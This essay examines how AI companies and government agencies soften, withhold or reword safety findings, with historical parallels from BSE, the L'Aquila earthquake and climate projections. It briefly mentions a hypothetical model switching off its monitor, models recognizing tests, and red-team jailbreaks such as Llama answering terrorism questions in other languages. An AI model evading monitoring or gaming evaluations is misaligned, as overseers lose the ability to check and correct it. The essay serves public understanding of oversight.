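Two months earlier, senior people at several developers had signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". According to Insider.gr's *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»*, the signatories included Amodei, his co-founder Jared Kaplan, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They wrote that industry, government and society might need the option to gain time to deal with emerging risks, and warned of intense competitive pressure on companies. They did not claim that anyone was hiding findings. Their signatures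 are good evidence that company leaders share the worry, but leaders can also publish far more of what their companies know than ordinary employees can.

### How the pressures work

Suppose a member of the safety team for the hypothetical model Heron reads the draft system card and sees that her team's "probably" has become "cannot rule out". She asks her manager to restore the original wording. He answers, correctly, that the new sentence is true and that the lawyers chose it.

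She then writes a paper about the trial with beginners. The company reviews papers before release, with good reason, since this one might help an attacker or reveal trade secrets. But a reviewer can also hold back a result because it is embarrassing, and the author may never learn which reason applied. Researchers soon learn which topics get approved and stop proposing the others, so there is no rejected paper for anyone to discover.

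Such a filter can mislead readers even if every published paper is accurate. Suppose a team completes ten studies, six reassuring and four alarming, and the company publishes all six reassuring ones but only one alarming one. Then 86 percent of the published papers are reassuring, compared with 60 percent of all the studies.

If she goes public, her confidentiality agreement still covers the trial's results, so she can say that she is frightened but not how much Heron helped the beginners. Confidentiality therefore pushes insiders toward general warnings, which are the easiest for a company to dismiss. Coxon's posts fit this pattern, though he may have had no damaging result to report.

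Speaking out could also cost her equity. Even where a company cannot take back vested equity, an employee who resigns or is fired usually loses whatever has not vested. Suppose she would lose $1 million, and her warning would lower the chance of a disaster that kills a million people by one in a million. On average, the warning would save one life, which US agencies typically value at more than $10 million when they weigh new rules. She would bear the whole cost, but nearly all of the benefit would go to strangers.

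Employees of a private company often depend on it to arrange sales of their shares, so the company can punish critics by leaving them out of these sales. Anthropic's shares now trade publicly, so it will have less of this power once the usual restrictions on sales after an IPO expire.

An employee may also stay silent for unselfish reasons. If she thinks her company is more careful than its rivals, she may worry that a scandal could slow it down and make the world less safe. Stanciuc describes Coxon's account of researchers who see the hazards clearly but continue because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. Coxon told Mills that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped justify pushing ahead. An employee may also fear that critics will use her words in a lawsuit or in a campaign for a law she opposes. A ban on restrictive contracts would not remove these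 worries.

Fear of being fired can also keep insiders quiet. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. Sayidali and colleagues report that the company denied any connection and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. *Grassley Probes Meta on Disclosures Alleging Company Disregarded Child Safety Risks* (2026), from Senator Chuck Grassley's office, describes an allegation that Meta fired two whistleblowers with excellent performance reviews after they cooperated with the Senate. Neither case concerned catastrophic risk, and retaliation has not been proven in either. But colleagues may still keep quiet if they can't tell whether a dismissal was retaliation.

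### Who comes forward

Testimony can establish that these pressures exist and how they work, especially when a contract or an internal message confirms it. It can't show how often companies soften or omit findings, because witnesses choose whether to come forward. Two people might come forward from a company whether ten employees or two hundred had seen softened findings.

It is also unclear whether insiders' public accounts overstate or understate the problem. People with strong fears are more likely to resign publicly, while those who think their employer is honest have little reason to say so, which would make the problem look larger than it is. But the employees who have seen the most damaging results may also have the strictest confidentiality terms and the most equity to lose, which would make it look smaller. A confidential survey of all safety staff at each developer, run by an outsider,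 would give a much better estimate.

### Protection in California

California's SB 53 gives special protection to a "covered employee", meaning one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Heron's safety tester would qualify, but an engineer who noticed Heron switching off its monitor might not if handling such risks was not part of his job. Coxon, as a pretraining researcher, might not have qualified either.

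Legislators removed contractors from these protections during drafting, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Developers often hire outside specialists to test models for dangerous capabilities, so the change excludes some of the people who see the most worrying results.

Under SB 53, a frontier developer may not silence or punish a covered employee who takes information to the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The list does not include journalists or Cal OES, although Cal OES receives the developers' own incident reports. The employee must have "reasonable cause to believe" either that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk or that the developer has violated SB 53.

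Sayidali and colleagues criticize the Act for protecting safety disclosures only where the risk reaches its catastrophic threshold. Their criticism overlooks the second ground for protection, under which the Heron tester could report the softened sentence as a materially misleading statement without showing that Heron was about to hurt anyone. It does apply to dangers that break no rule and fall below the threshold.

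Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel. To use it, an employee needs only to believe "in good faith" that the information indicates a danger or a violation, so an honest but poorly founded worry is enough. The company must send the employee monthly updates on its investigation and share reports with its officers and directors every quarter, except with anyone accused in them. The ban on retaliation still protects only employees who had reasonable cause for their belief. An employee whose worry proves unreasonable has to rely mainly on anonymity, which may offer little protection in a team of six people who all know about the same trial.

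The Act's rules on evidence favor employees. If an employee shows that a protected report probably contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed her anyway. The executive OpenAI fired in January could not easily have used this rule, because child safety is outside the Act's definition of catastrophic risk.

Employees outside the covered group can still use California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegal conduct. Starting in 2027, the attorney general must publish anonymized information each year about the reports from covered employees that his office has reviewed. This will be the first official count of such reports, though it won't include people who had concerns but didn't report them.

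Anthropic's staff gained another protection when the company went public in November. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of listed companies who report suspected securities fraud, even if they report it only to a manager. An employee who thought the prospectus misled investors about a known incident could use it. Employees of a private company generally have to report to the SEC to get similar protection under federal securities law.

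### The EU and the federal bill

The EU's whistleblower directive has covered violations of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It protects employees, contractors, former staff and job applicants if they had reasonable grounds to believe their report was true. Unlike SB 53, it also protects some people who go to the press, for example when authorities fail to act in time or the public faces imminent danger. But it covers breaches of law rather than danger itself, and an engineer in San Francisco may find it hard to enforce against an American employer.

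In the United States, Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act on 15 May 2025. It would protect people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if the danger breaks no law and falls below California's threshold. Grassley has argued that companies' severance and confidentiality agreements deter staff from going to the government, and his office reports that 22 groups support the bill.

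| | SB 53 | California's general law | EU directive | Federal bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is protected | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees | Employees, contractors, former staff, job applicants | Current and former employees, contractors |
| What they can report | Danger from a catastrophic risk; violations of SB 53 | Illegal conduct | Violations of the AI Act | Substantial and specific dangers; security weaknesses; violations of federal AI law |
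| Going to the press | Not protected | Generally not protected | Protected in some cases | Not among the listed routes |
| Status | In force | In force | In force for the AI Act since August 2026 | Pending |

According to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*, the federal bill would let employees take a warning to Congress, the Justice Department or their own boss, and a worker who suffered retaliation could win reinstatement and double back pay. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) includes contractors among those the bill covers, while Sayidali and colleagues treat their inclusion as an improvement in a later version. Unlike the SEC's program, the bill offers no financial reward, so it would make speaking out less risky but would not compensate anyone for the equity they gave up by resigning.

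Grassley tried to pass the bill in late September 2026 by unanimous consent, a procedure that a single senator can block, and the bill was still pending in early November. In June, he and Senator Chris Coons had also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress was still working on at the start of December. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

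Another proposal, the FRONTIER Act, could affect California's protections. As introduced in July, it would replace state frontier safety laws with federal rules, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Lau and colleagues report that Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor, has since been rewriting it to override only weaker state laws. That version would override SB 53's employee protections only if they were weaker than the federal ones.

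## What public bodies publish, withhold and reword

Government agencies that test AI models also decide which findings to publish and how to word them. Their decisions leave more written records than a company's do, in drafts, orders, web pages and letters from legislators, but these records seldom include the reasons. Most claims about motive come from anonymous officials or are inferred from the timing of a decision.

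### An exercise that went unpublished

In October 2024, about 40 researchers spent two days at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia, trying to get past the safeguards of several AI systems. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that also houses CAISI, ran the exercise with the nonprofit Humane Intelligence. The researchers found 139 new ways around the safeguards. Meta's Llama model, for example, gave information about joining terrorist groups when users asked in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati. The researchers completed a report, but NIST never published it, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, which retells a WIRED investigation from August 2025.

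The organizers have confirmed much of this in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025), which describes how they chose the testers from the 30 best performers in an online round with 457 participants. The paper names NIST as their partner for the online round but attributes the Arlington event to "an undisclosed U.S. government partner", and it omits the number of flaws found.

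The reason for withholding the report is much less certain. Several people told WIRED that NIST wanted to avoid a clash with the incoming Trump administration. One participant suspected resistance to work on diversity and inclusion. NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment. The conference ended 86 days before Trump took office, so if the first account is right, officials under President Biden probably made the original decision. A former NIST employee said it was already "very difficult" to publish such studies under Biden.

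A less political motive is also possible. The exercise was partly meant to test whether NIST's own list of AI risks was useful to testers, who reportedly found some of its categories too vague. An agency might hesitate to publish a report that criticizes its own work, though nobody has offered evidence that this happened.

Other federal bodies published the results of similar exercises. The Defense Department hired Humane Intelligence to test AI for military medicine and described the work publicly in January 2025, during the same change of administration. CDO Magazine quotes the official in charge, who expected the test data to shape future research. After a much larger public exercise in 2023, the White House's *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* (2023) set out a sensible order for releasing results. Companies would get the data first to improve their models,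 and a full report would follow. The organizers published that report in 2024. CAISI itself later summarized a bigger competition in NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*.

The Arlington exercise shows that a finished government report on AI safety can go unpublished for at least a year without an official explanation. It is weaker evidence that officials hide catastrophic risks. Testers got guidance for cyberattacks from some systems, but the organizers also wanted to cover much milder harms, such as leaks of private data and unhealthy emotional attachment to chatbots.

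### The halt to CAISI's reports

In June 2026 Trump administration officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on the most capable models while agencies carried out a new executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarizes a Wall Street Journal story based on unnamed sources. The sources linked the decision to fears that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. A White House spokeswoman told the Journal only that "numerous agencies" contribute to the president's AI agenda.

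The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* sets up a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models and lets officials share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". Developers can voluntarily give the government early access to a model for up to 30 days, under nondisclosure terms. The order contains no instruction to stop publishing, but it doesn't provide for the public to see any of the results.

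If the pause was meant to last only until agencies had carried out the order, it should have ended in August. The order set a 60-day deadline for the testing arrangements, and the White House announced on 3 August that they were final. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported at the time that the White House had not released the document, the measures it would use or the starting date. The framework was still secret in September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026). *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void* (HeadTopics), an aggregator's version of another outlet's story, later reported that CAISI had released none of its regular assessments since August.

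Public bodies still published some material after June. In July CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute jointly published a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. They found that its safeguards "did not prevent it from attempting cyber exploit development", as quoted in Khanna's (2026) letter to the Commerce Secretary. NIST also lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, another Chinese model. In October NIST and two security agencies issued ten voluntary practices for responding to incidents during training and testing, including notifying the government, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

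Since 2025, most of CAISI's published assessments of individual models have been of Chinese ones. One explanation is that officials want to protect American companies from bad publicity. Senator Budd, a Republican who asked the White House to let CAISI keep publishing, praised its reports for helping businesses "avoid unsafe Chinese platforms" (Budd, 2026). A more innocent explanation is that anyone can download the Chinese models, so CAISI doesn't have to sign a confidentiality agreement or worry about losing access.

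Neither explanation accounts for everything. Khanna, a Democrat, complains that CAISI has stopped reporting whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party propaganda, although the administration's AI Action Plan told CAISI to study this and publish its evaluations as appropriate. If the administration only wanted to embarrass China, it would have kept publishing those results.

Disorganization may explain part of the silence. The White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days in April. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July, and NIST's director has run CAISI on an acting basis since. An office without a permanent head may have nobody willing to approve a controversial report. Disorganization wouldn't explain why the Commerce Department in May deleted a web page about CAISI's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI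 agency we need* reports that the department gave no reason for the deletion.

### What Britain, the EU and China publish

The UK's AI Security Institute said in early 2024 that it would publish only some of its results, leaving out proprietary, sensitive and national security information. It would also keep its methods confidential, so that developers couldn't prepare their models for the tests. That May it published results for five leading models, using color names such as "Red" and "Purple" and not identifying the companies that had made them. All five were highly vulnerable to simple attempts to get round their safeguards.

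The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, drew on tests of more than 30 models. In one comparison, expert testers needed about 10 minutes to find a general way around one model's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than 7 hours for a model released six months later. The comparison shows the public that safeguards improved a great deal and that experts could still defeat them, without helping anyone do so. A hospital or a bank can't use it to decide which model to buy. Outsiders also can't tell how many tests the institute has completed but published nothing about.

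Government testers tell developers more than they tell the public. According to NIST, the US AI Safety Institute planned to work with its British counterpart to give Anthropic and OpenAI feedback on possible safety improvements, under agreements from August 2024. Sharing feedback privately is reasonable before a release, because only the company can fix the model. But if the institute never publishes the feedback, outsiders can't check whether the company acted on it.

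In the EU, the main change in 2026 came on 2 August, when the European Commission gained the power to evaluate models itself. The AI Act does not require it to publish the results, so the Commission, like the American and British institutes, will have to decide what to publish.

China requires companies to register chatbots and similar services before offering them to the public, and the process includes a security assessment. The Cyberspace Administration of China publishes the names and providers of registered services, but not the assessments. An amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, calls for closer monitoring of AI risks but doesn't create a public reporting system like California's.

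### Dropping the word "safety"

Officials have also changed the words they use for AI and its risks. The table gives the wording before and after each change, and the official reason for it.

| Change | Before | After | Official reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute, February 2025 | "AI Safety Institute" | "AI Security Institute" | To focus on serious risks with security implications |
| NIST's agreement with research partners, March 2025 | Asks for skills in "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" | Omits all three and gives priority to "reducing ideological bias" | None reported |
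| US institute, June 2025 | "AI Safety Institute" | "Center for AI Standards and Innovation" | "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards" |
| NIST's research consortium, May 2026 | "safe and trustworthy AI" | "AI innovation and adoption" | New goals and the president's AI Action Plan |
| US federal agencies, September 2026 | "Artificial Intelligence" | "Super Intelligence" | To convey what the technology can do |

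Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute days after a summit in Paris where Vice President JD Vance said that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety", a remark quoted in Axios' *How AI safety is dying in government* (2025). No published document shows that Britain made the change to please Washington, though the timing suggests it. The government said the new name reflected a focus on security, which fits what the institute did next. It dropped its work on bias and the spread of disinformation, as Fortune (2025) reports, but kept its work on biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks, so the change had little effect on its work on catastrophic risk.

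In March 2025, WIRED reported the new wording of the US research agreement, which went to members of a consortium of companies, universities and nonprofits that work with the institute. NIST also removed a request that members help detect models that discriminate by race, sex, age or wealth. Researchers who wanted to stay in the consortium had a reason to describe their work in the new terms, so their research may have changed less than their descriptions of it.

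The American AI Safety Institute's new name omits the word "safety". A few days before the official announcement, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported a name that kept it. Either somebody removed the word at the last moment or the report was wrong. The institute continued testing models under its new name and expanded its agreements with developers in May 2026. Fall called independent measurement "essential to understanding frontier AI and its national security implications", according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

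The consortium dropped "safety" from its name a year after the institute did. NIST told The National (2026) and other outlets that the change reflected the group's "newly expanded goals". Existing members had to sign an amendment to stay. Despite the name change, NIST restarted the consortium's task group on chemical and biological security.

The institute's new mission probably matters more than its new name. In 2024 NIST described the tests as a way to advance "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI. CAISI's current duties include helping to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". If CAISI published a finding that an American model was seriously dangerous, a European regulator could use it to restrict the model. CAISI therefore has a reason to withhold such a finding, although nobody has shown that it has done so.

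### "Super Intelligence"

On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI". CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The order mentions only the technology's "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities", but Trump had complained that "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* attributes the change to the public's increasingly negative view of AI and cites a poll in which 71 percent of respondents preferred stricter guardrails.

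The order defines Super Intelligence as the technologies that the law already calls artificial intelligence, so the term includes the chatbot on America.gov that answers questions about government services. Researchers, however, have long used "superintelligence" to mean a system far more capable than people at nearly everything, which doesn't exist yet. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic meant such a system when he wrote that his company had no plan to "solve alignment for superintelligence".

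An official who now writes "we do not yet know how to control super intelligence" could mean today's chatbots or a future system that might escape human control. She can still make her meaning clear, for example by describing the future system at length, but its usual name no longer distinguishes it from today's chatbots. The order probably wasn't meant to create this ambiguity, since a government trying to play down the danger would hardly choose the more alarming term.

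### The EU's shrinking list of risks

Independent experts drafted the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for the Commission, which published three drafts before the final version. The list of systemic risks that every provider must assess became shorter along the way:

- **November 2024:** cyber offense, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, loss of control, automated AI research, persuasion and manipulation, and "large-scale discrimination".
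- **December 2024:** discrimination became "large-scale, illegal discrimination" and loss of control became "loss of human oversight". Automated AI research lost its separate entry.
- **March 2025:** discrimination moved to a second list of risks for providers to consider, and "loss of control" returned. Four risks remained on the main list.
- **July 2025:** the final text kept these four. Providers must also consider risks to areas such as public health and fundamental rights, but they decide for themselves whether any of these is systemic.

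The drafters' legal argument for removing discrimination from the compulsory risks was that the AI Act ties systemic risk to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and much weaker models can discriminate too. Several members of the European Parliament who had helped negotiate the Act objected that the drafters were making optional what legislators had meant to be compulsory. Campaigners blamed lobbying. The drafters did hold separate workshops for model providers, but no published document connects those meetings to the change.

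The most important deletion for catastrophic risk was the separate entry for automated AI research, which developers themselves now discuss as a danger. Automated AI research remains only as a capability that providers should consider when they look for sources of risk.

### How the International AI Safety Report is written

The *International AI Safety Report* is the closest thing to an official consensus on these dangers. A team of more than 30 people, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, wrote the second edition, published in February 2026. Outside specialists reviewed early drafts. The team then sent a combined draft to senior academic advisers, civil society groups, 18 companies and a panel of experts nominated by governments and international organizations. The companies included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, so several reviewers worked for developers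 of the systems whose risks the report describes.

Reviewers could comment on the text but not veto it. The writers had "full discretion" over the content and included feedback "where appropriate", according to Bengio and colleagues. Governments approve the summaries of United Nations climate reports line by line, but they did not approve this text that way. That protects the writers from diplomatic pressure, but it also means no government has committed itself to the findings. According to a disclaimer at the front, the report doesn't necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it.

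The UK's AI Security Institute provided part of the secretariat, and the British government owns the copyright. This gives Britain some influence over the process, but the published account contains no sign that Britain used it to change the findings.

The panel listed in the 2026 edition includes nominees from 29 countries, among them China, India and the United Kingdom, and from the EU, the OECD and the United Nations. The United States backed the first edition but is not listed in the second, which Bengio confirmed to TIME it had declined to support. Support means little more than nominating an expert and agreeing to be listed, so the US absence reflects US policy and doesn't weaken the science.

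The second edition also covers less than the first, leaving out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental harm to concentrate on risks that arise with the most advanced models. Bengio explains in his foreword that rigorous analysis is especially valuable where uncertainty is high, and that a narrower report complements the work of a new UN scientific panel. The British institute removed much the same subjects, but the second edition explains the change and directs readers to other sources.

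The report separates harms that are "already materialising" from others that "remain more uncertain but could be severe". Its summary describes three paths for AI progress up to 2030 as "plausible": slowing, continuing at the present rate, or speeding up dramatically. A minister deciding how much to spend on preparations would also want to know which is most likely.

Biological weapons provide a good test of how the report words a risk, because its sources are public. In its opening list of developments, it tells readers that several companies added safeguards in 2025 after tests "could not rule out the possibility" that new models would "meaningfully help novices" make such weapons. Two of the companies had put it differently:

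- Anthropic wrote in May 2025 that it could no longer clearly rule out this kind of risk for Claude Opus 4, as it had for earlier models.
- OpenAI wrote that July that it had no "definitive evidence" that its ChatGPT agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but was taking precautions anyway.

The report describes the whole group's position with Anthropic's phrase "could not rule out", which emphasizes the danger. OpenAI's original phrase, "no definitive evidence", emphasized the doubt, so the report makes OpenAI sound slightly more worried than it did. The change is small, and OpenAI did treat the model as if it were dangerous.

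The report's sentence also omits the size of the effect. In Anthropic's trial, people planning how to acquire a biological weapon scored an average of 63 percent with Claude Opus 4 and 25 percent with only the internet. The groups were small and the margins of error wide, so Anthropic worded its findings cautiously. A sentence that covers several companies can't include every result, but readers would have learned more from the two percentages than from "could not rule out", which would also be true if Claude had raised the score from 25 percent to 30.

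### The case for restraint

Officials have good reasons to withhold some of what they know, most obviously that published findings can help attackers. The 139 methods from Arlington were a ready-made list of attacks. Publishing them would have been particularly risky for Llama, because Meta can't update the copies people run on their own computers.

An agency can often avoid this problem by waiting until a flaw is fixed before publishing, or by leaving out the method. In 2025 CAISI found two flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT agent that together could let an attacker take control of it. OpenAI fixed them within one business day and then disclosed them, reporting that the attack worked about half the time. In October 2026 Scale AI published the first results from DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions developed with CAISI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*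 reports that the best of about 30 models answered roughly 67 percent correctly. Models usually answered even when they identified the information as potentially dangerous. Scale kept the test data private, partly because developers could otherwise train their models on it and make the test useless.

Even a bare result can help an attacker choose a model, though. CAISI and the British institute reported that Kimi K3's safeguards had failed to stop it attempting cyberattacks, and attackers could learn from this that the model might be useful to them. The institutes presumably thought that attackers would find out quickly anyway by trying the model, while companies considering whether to use it needed the warning.

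Trade secrets are a weaker reason for withholding test results after a model is released. A government tester may learn how a company trained a model, when it plans to release it and what it will be able to do. A competitor could profit from all three, but most of this information loses its value on the day of release. The American and British institutes tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it in October 2024, and published their report four weeks later. The Center for AI Policy's *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails* (2024) found "significant shortcomings" in the results for both biological capabilities and safeguards. The report was useful to a critic of the company without revealing how to build Claude. Companies have a stronger claim to secrecy for models they use only internally, because those models have no release date after which the information becomes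 harmless.

Some tests depend on classified knowledge. To judge whether a model gives correct instructions for a nuclear weapon, a tester has to know the correct instructions, and the questions alone could reveal what the government considers important. Results can still be published. Anthropic worked with the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons on a system that detects dangerous conversations about nuclear technology, and in 2025 it announced that the system had been about 96 percent accurate in early tests, though the underlying tests stayed secret. But the company had good news to announce, and there is no comparable public example of a classified test that a model failed.

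Classification can also cover too much. The executive order of June 2026 classifies the process for measuring cyber capabilities, which protects the test questions. That reason for secrecy doesn't apply to the voluntary framework, which deals with how companies and agencies work together. Londoño (2026) criticizes the framework's secrecy in *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that generally opposes heavy regulation. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects to having people accept AI's high-stakes results on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence". An agency could publish the rules, the names of the models tested and the dates without revealing any test questions.

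Officials also worry that developers, who cooperate voluntarily, will refuse the next test after a report they dislike. Experience so far suggests this danger is smaller than officials may fear. Anthropic and OpenAI kept working with the institute after it published reports on their models in late 2024. Google, Microsoft and xAI had seen those reports and still signed agreements in 2026. In early June, about a week before news of the halt, OpenAI called for CAISI to be strengthened, according to Gizmodo. However, the companies may have known in advance that those reports would be mild, or been able to influence them. If a company ever threatened to withdraw over a harsher report and the agency gave in, the public would probably not hear about it.

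The harm a false alarm could do is the hardest of these reasons to test. Wrongly announcing that a model could help amateurs make a pathogen would hurt the developer and might make people pay less attention to the next warning. CAISI has an annual budget of $10 million, according to HeadTopics, and can't repeat every test many times. But it can publish a result and state how uncertain it is, as it and the British institute did when they released an assessment of Kimi K3, which they called "preliminary", in the same month as the model.

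Agencies can also judge a model safer than it is, because models increasingly recognize when they are being tested, as Bengio and colleagues warn. Keeping a test secret doesn't prevent this mistake and may prolong it, because outside researchers can't point out flaws in a test they don't know about.

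## What happened when officials played down earlier dangers

Nobody can yet check forecasts of an AI catastrophe against the outcome, but people can check forecasts about some older dangers, because the harm has happened and inquiries, courts and historians have opened the files. Most of these cases became famous because things went badly, and people soon forget officials whose reassurances prove right. Famous cases can therefore show how officials and companies come to play down a danger, but not how often they do it.

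### Mad cow disease in Britain

British government vets identified a new brain disease in cattle, bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), in late 1986. For the first half of 1987, the State Veterinary Service barred its staff from releasing information about the disease. Lord Phillips, the judge who later led an inquiry into the epidemic, concluded that this embargo had slowed the government's collection of data on how far BSE had spread. Vets who had never heard of the disease were unlikely to report it.

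The main question was whether people could catch BSE by eating beef. In February 1989 a group of scientists led by the zoologist Sir Richard Southwood advised that this was "most unlikely", but added that if they were wrong, "the implications would be extremely serious". Ministers and officials kept repeating the reassurance and mostly dropped the caveat. They also treated the advice as settled science, though Southwood's group had relied heavily on an analogy with scrapie, a similar sheep disease that people do not seem to catch. In May 1990, after a cat had died of a related illness, the chief medical officer announced that everyone could eat beef safely. The agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter a burger in front of television cameras.

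On 20 March 1996, ministers told Parliament that ten young people had a new variant of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disease, and that BSE was the most likely cause. Within a week, the European Union banned exports of British beef. The variant has since killed 178 people in Britain.

The Los Angeles Times article *Britain Minimized ‘Mad Cow’ Illness, Report Says* describes the October 2000 report of the Phillips inquiry into BSE as an indictment of a culture of secrecy. But Phillips also found that the government "did not lie to the public about BSE". Ministers believed the risk was remote and wanted to prevent an alarmist overreaction.

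Their advisers had shaped that belief. According to The Independent, Phillips and his colleagues found that advisory committees had repeatedly watered down their assessments for fear of alarming the public. A minister who read a toned-down assessment and then left out its caveats could sincerely give the public more reassurance than the evidence supported. The same could happen at an AI company if a safety team softens its report to executives and the executives soften it again for the system card.

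The reassurance also weakened the precautions. In 1989 the government banned the parts of cattle most likely to carry the infection, such as brain and spinal cord, from human food. But slaughterhouse workers and inspectors had heard the same public reassurances, and many were careless about removing the spinal cord. Phillips found that officials had not explained the possible risk to humans even to the people enforcing the rules.

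He concluded that people felt betrayed in March 1996 and that the disease had also damaged confidence in official statements about risk. He based this on testimony and documents, and did not measure trust before and after. The government nevertheless acted as though it had to win trust back. It set up the Food Standards Agency, which Just Food describes as a response to the crisis. The agency's founding law lets it publish its advice to ministers, a power that would matter at CAISI, where officials can halt publication.

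### The L'Aquila earthquake

Small earthquakes had been shaking L'Aquila, a city in central Italy, for months when members of the government's Major Risks Commission met there on 31 March 2009. A local technician had frightened residents with earthquake predictions based on radon gas. In a phone call that police recorded, Guido Bertolaso, the head of Italy's Civil Protection Department, described the meeting as a "media operation" to calm people.

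According to the minutes, the seismologist Enzo Boschi told the meeting that a large earthquake was unlikely in the near future but that nobody could rule one out. Bertolaso's deputy, Bernardo De Bernardinis, was much more reassuring in a television interview recorded shortly before the meeting. He called the situation favorable because the tremors were releasing energy, and he agreed when the interviewer suggested that people have a glass of wine.

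The energy argument was wrong. An earthquake releases about 32 times as much energy as one that is a full magnitude smaller. A magnitude-4.1 tremor had shaken the city the day before the meeting. To release as much energy as the magnitude-6.3 earthquake that followed would take

10^(1.5 × (6.3 − 4.1)) = 10^3.3 ≈ 2,000

tremors of that size.

The large earthquake struck in the early hours of 6 April and killed 309 people. Many families in L'Aquila traditionally spent the night outdoors after a strong tremor. Prosecutors argued that De Bernardinis's statements had persuaded residents to sleep indoors, as Live Science's *L'Aquila Earthquake Scientists Win Manslaughter Appeal* reports. They charged him and six scientists with manslaughter over 29 of the deaths, according to Eos. In October 2012 a court sentenced all seven to six years in prison.

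Scientists around the world protested that nobody can predict earthquakes. Some press reports encouraged the view that the defendants were tried for failing to do so. South China Morning Post, for example, wrote that they had faced jail "for failing to predict" the earthquake, although it then explained that the court had convicted them of negligently playing down the risk. The trial judge wrote that he had not punished anyone for a failed prediction, and blamed the scientists for a superficial assessment that ignored much of what they knew about the city's buildings and history. The scientists themselves attributed the affair to miscommunication, according to Physics Today's *Italian court clears seismologists of manslaughter charges* (2014).

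In November 2014 an appeals court acquitted the six scientists and cut De Bernardinis's sentence to two years. Residents outside shouted "shame" and complained that the state had acquitted itself, as Scientific American's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk* reports. A year later Italy's highest court upheld both parts of the decision, leaving De Bernardinis's conviction in place, according to Physics Today's *Italian scientists acquitted in L’Aquila earthquake case* (2015). *Verdict of the Supreme Court*, from INGV, the geophysics institute where two of the defendants had worked, summarizes the outcome for the six scientists as a finding that no crime had taken place. In effect the courts accepted the scientists' uncertain assessment but punished the official who had presented it as a promise of safety.

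A frank statement would not have required an evacuation. Van Stiphout, Wiemer and Marzocchi (2010) compared the forecast risk with the cost of moving people out, and found the probability too low to justify evacuating the whole city. But residents already had an easy precaution, which was to sleep outside. Officials could have told them that a large earthquake was unlikely but more likely than usual, and that anyone in an old stone house who preferred to sleep outside had good reason to. The reassurance did harm because it discouraged people from taking this precaution.

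The trial also gave experts a reason to say less, or to warn more often. The commission's president resigned in protest after the 2012 verdict. In January 2013 officials in Tuscany passed on a warning that more tremors were possible, and thousands of people spent a winter night outdoors, but no large earthquake followed.

### Climate assessments

Scientists can also understate a danger when no official asks them to. In *Climate Change Prediction: Erring on the Side of Least Drama?*, Keynyn Brysse and colleagues (2013) compared earlier projections with what had happened since, focusing on those of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. Some important effects, including sea-level rise, had outpaced the projections. Brysse and colleagues suggest that scientific norms such as restraint, skepticism and moderation are part of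 the cause. A scientist who wants to look sober will ask for stronger evidence before publishing a dramatic result than a mild one.

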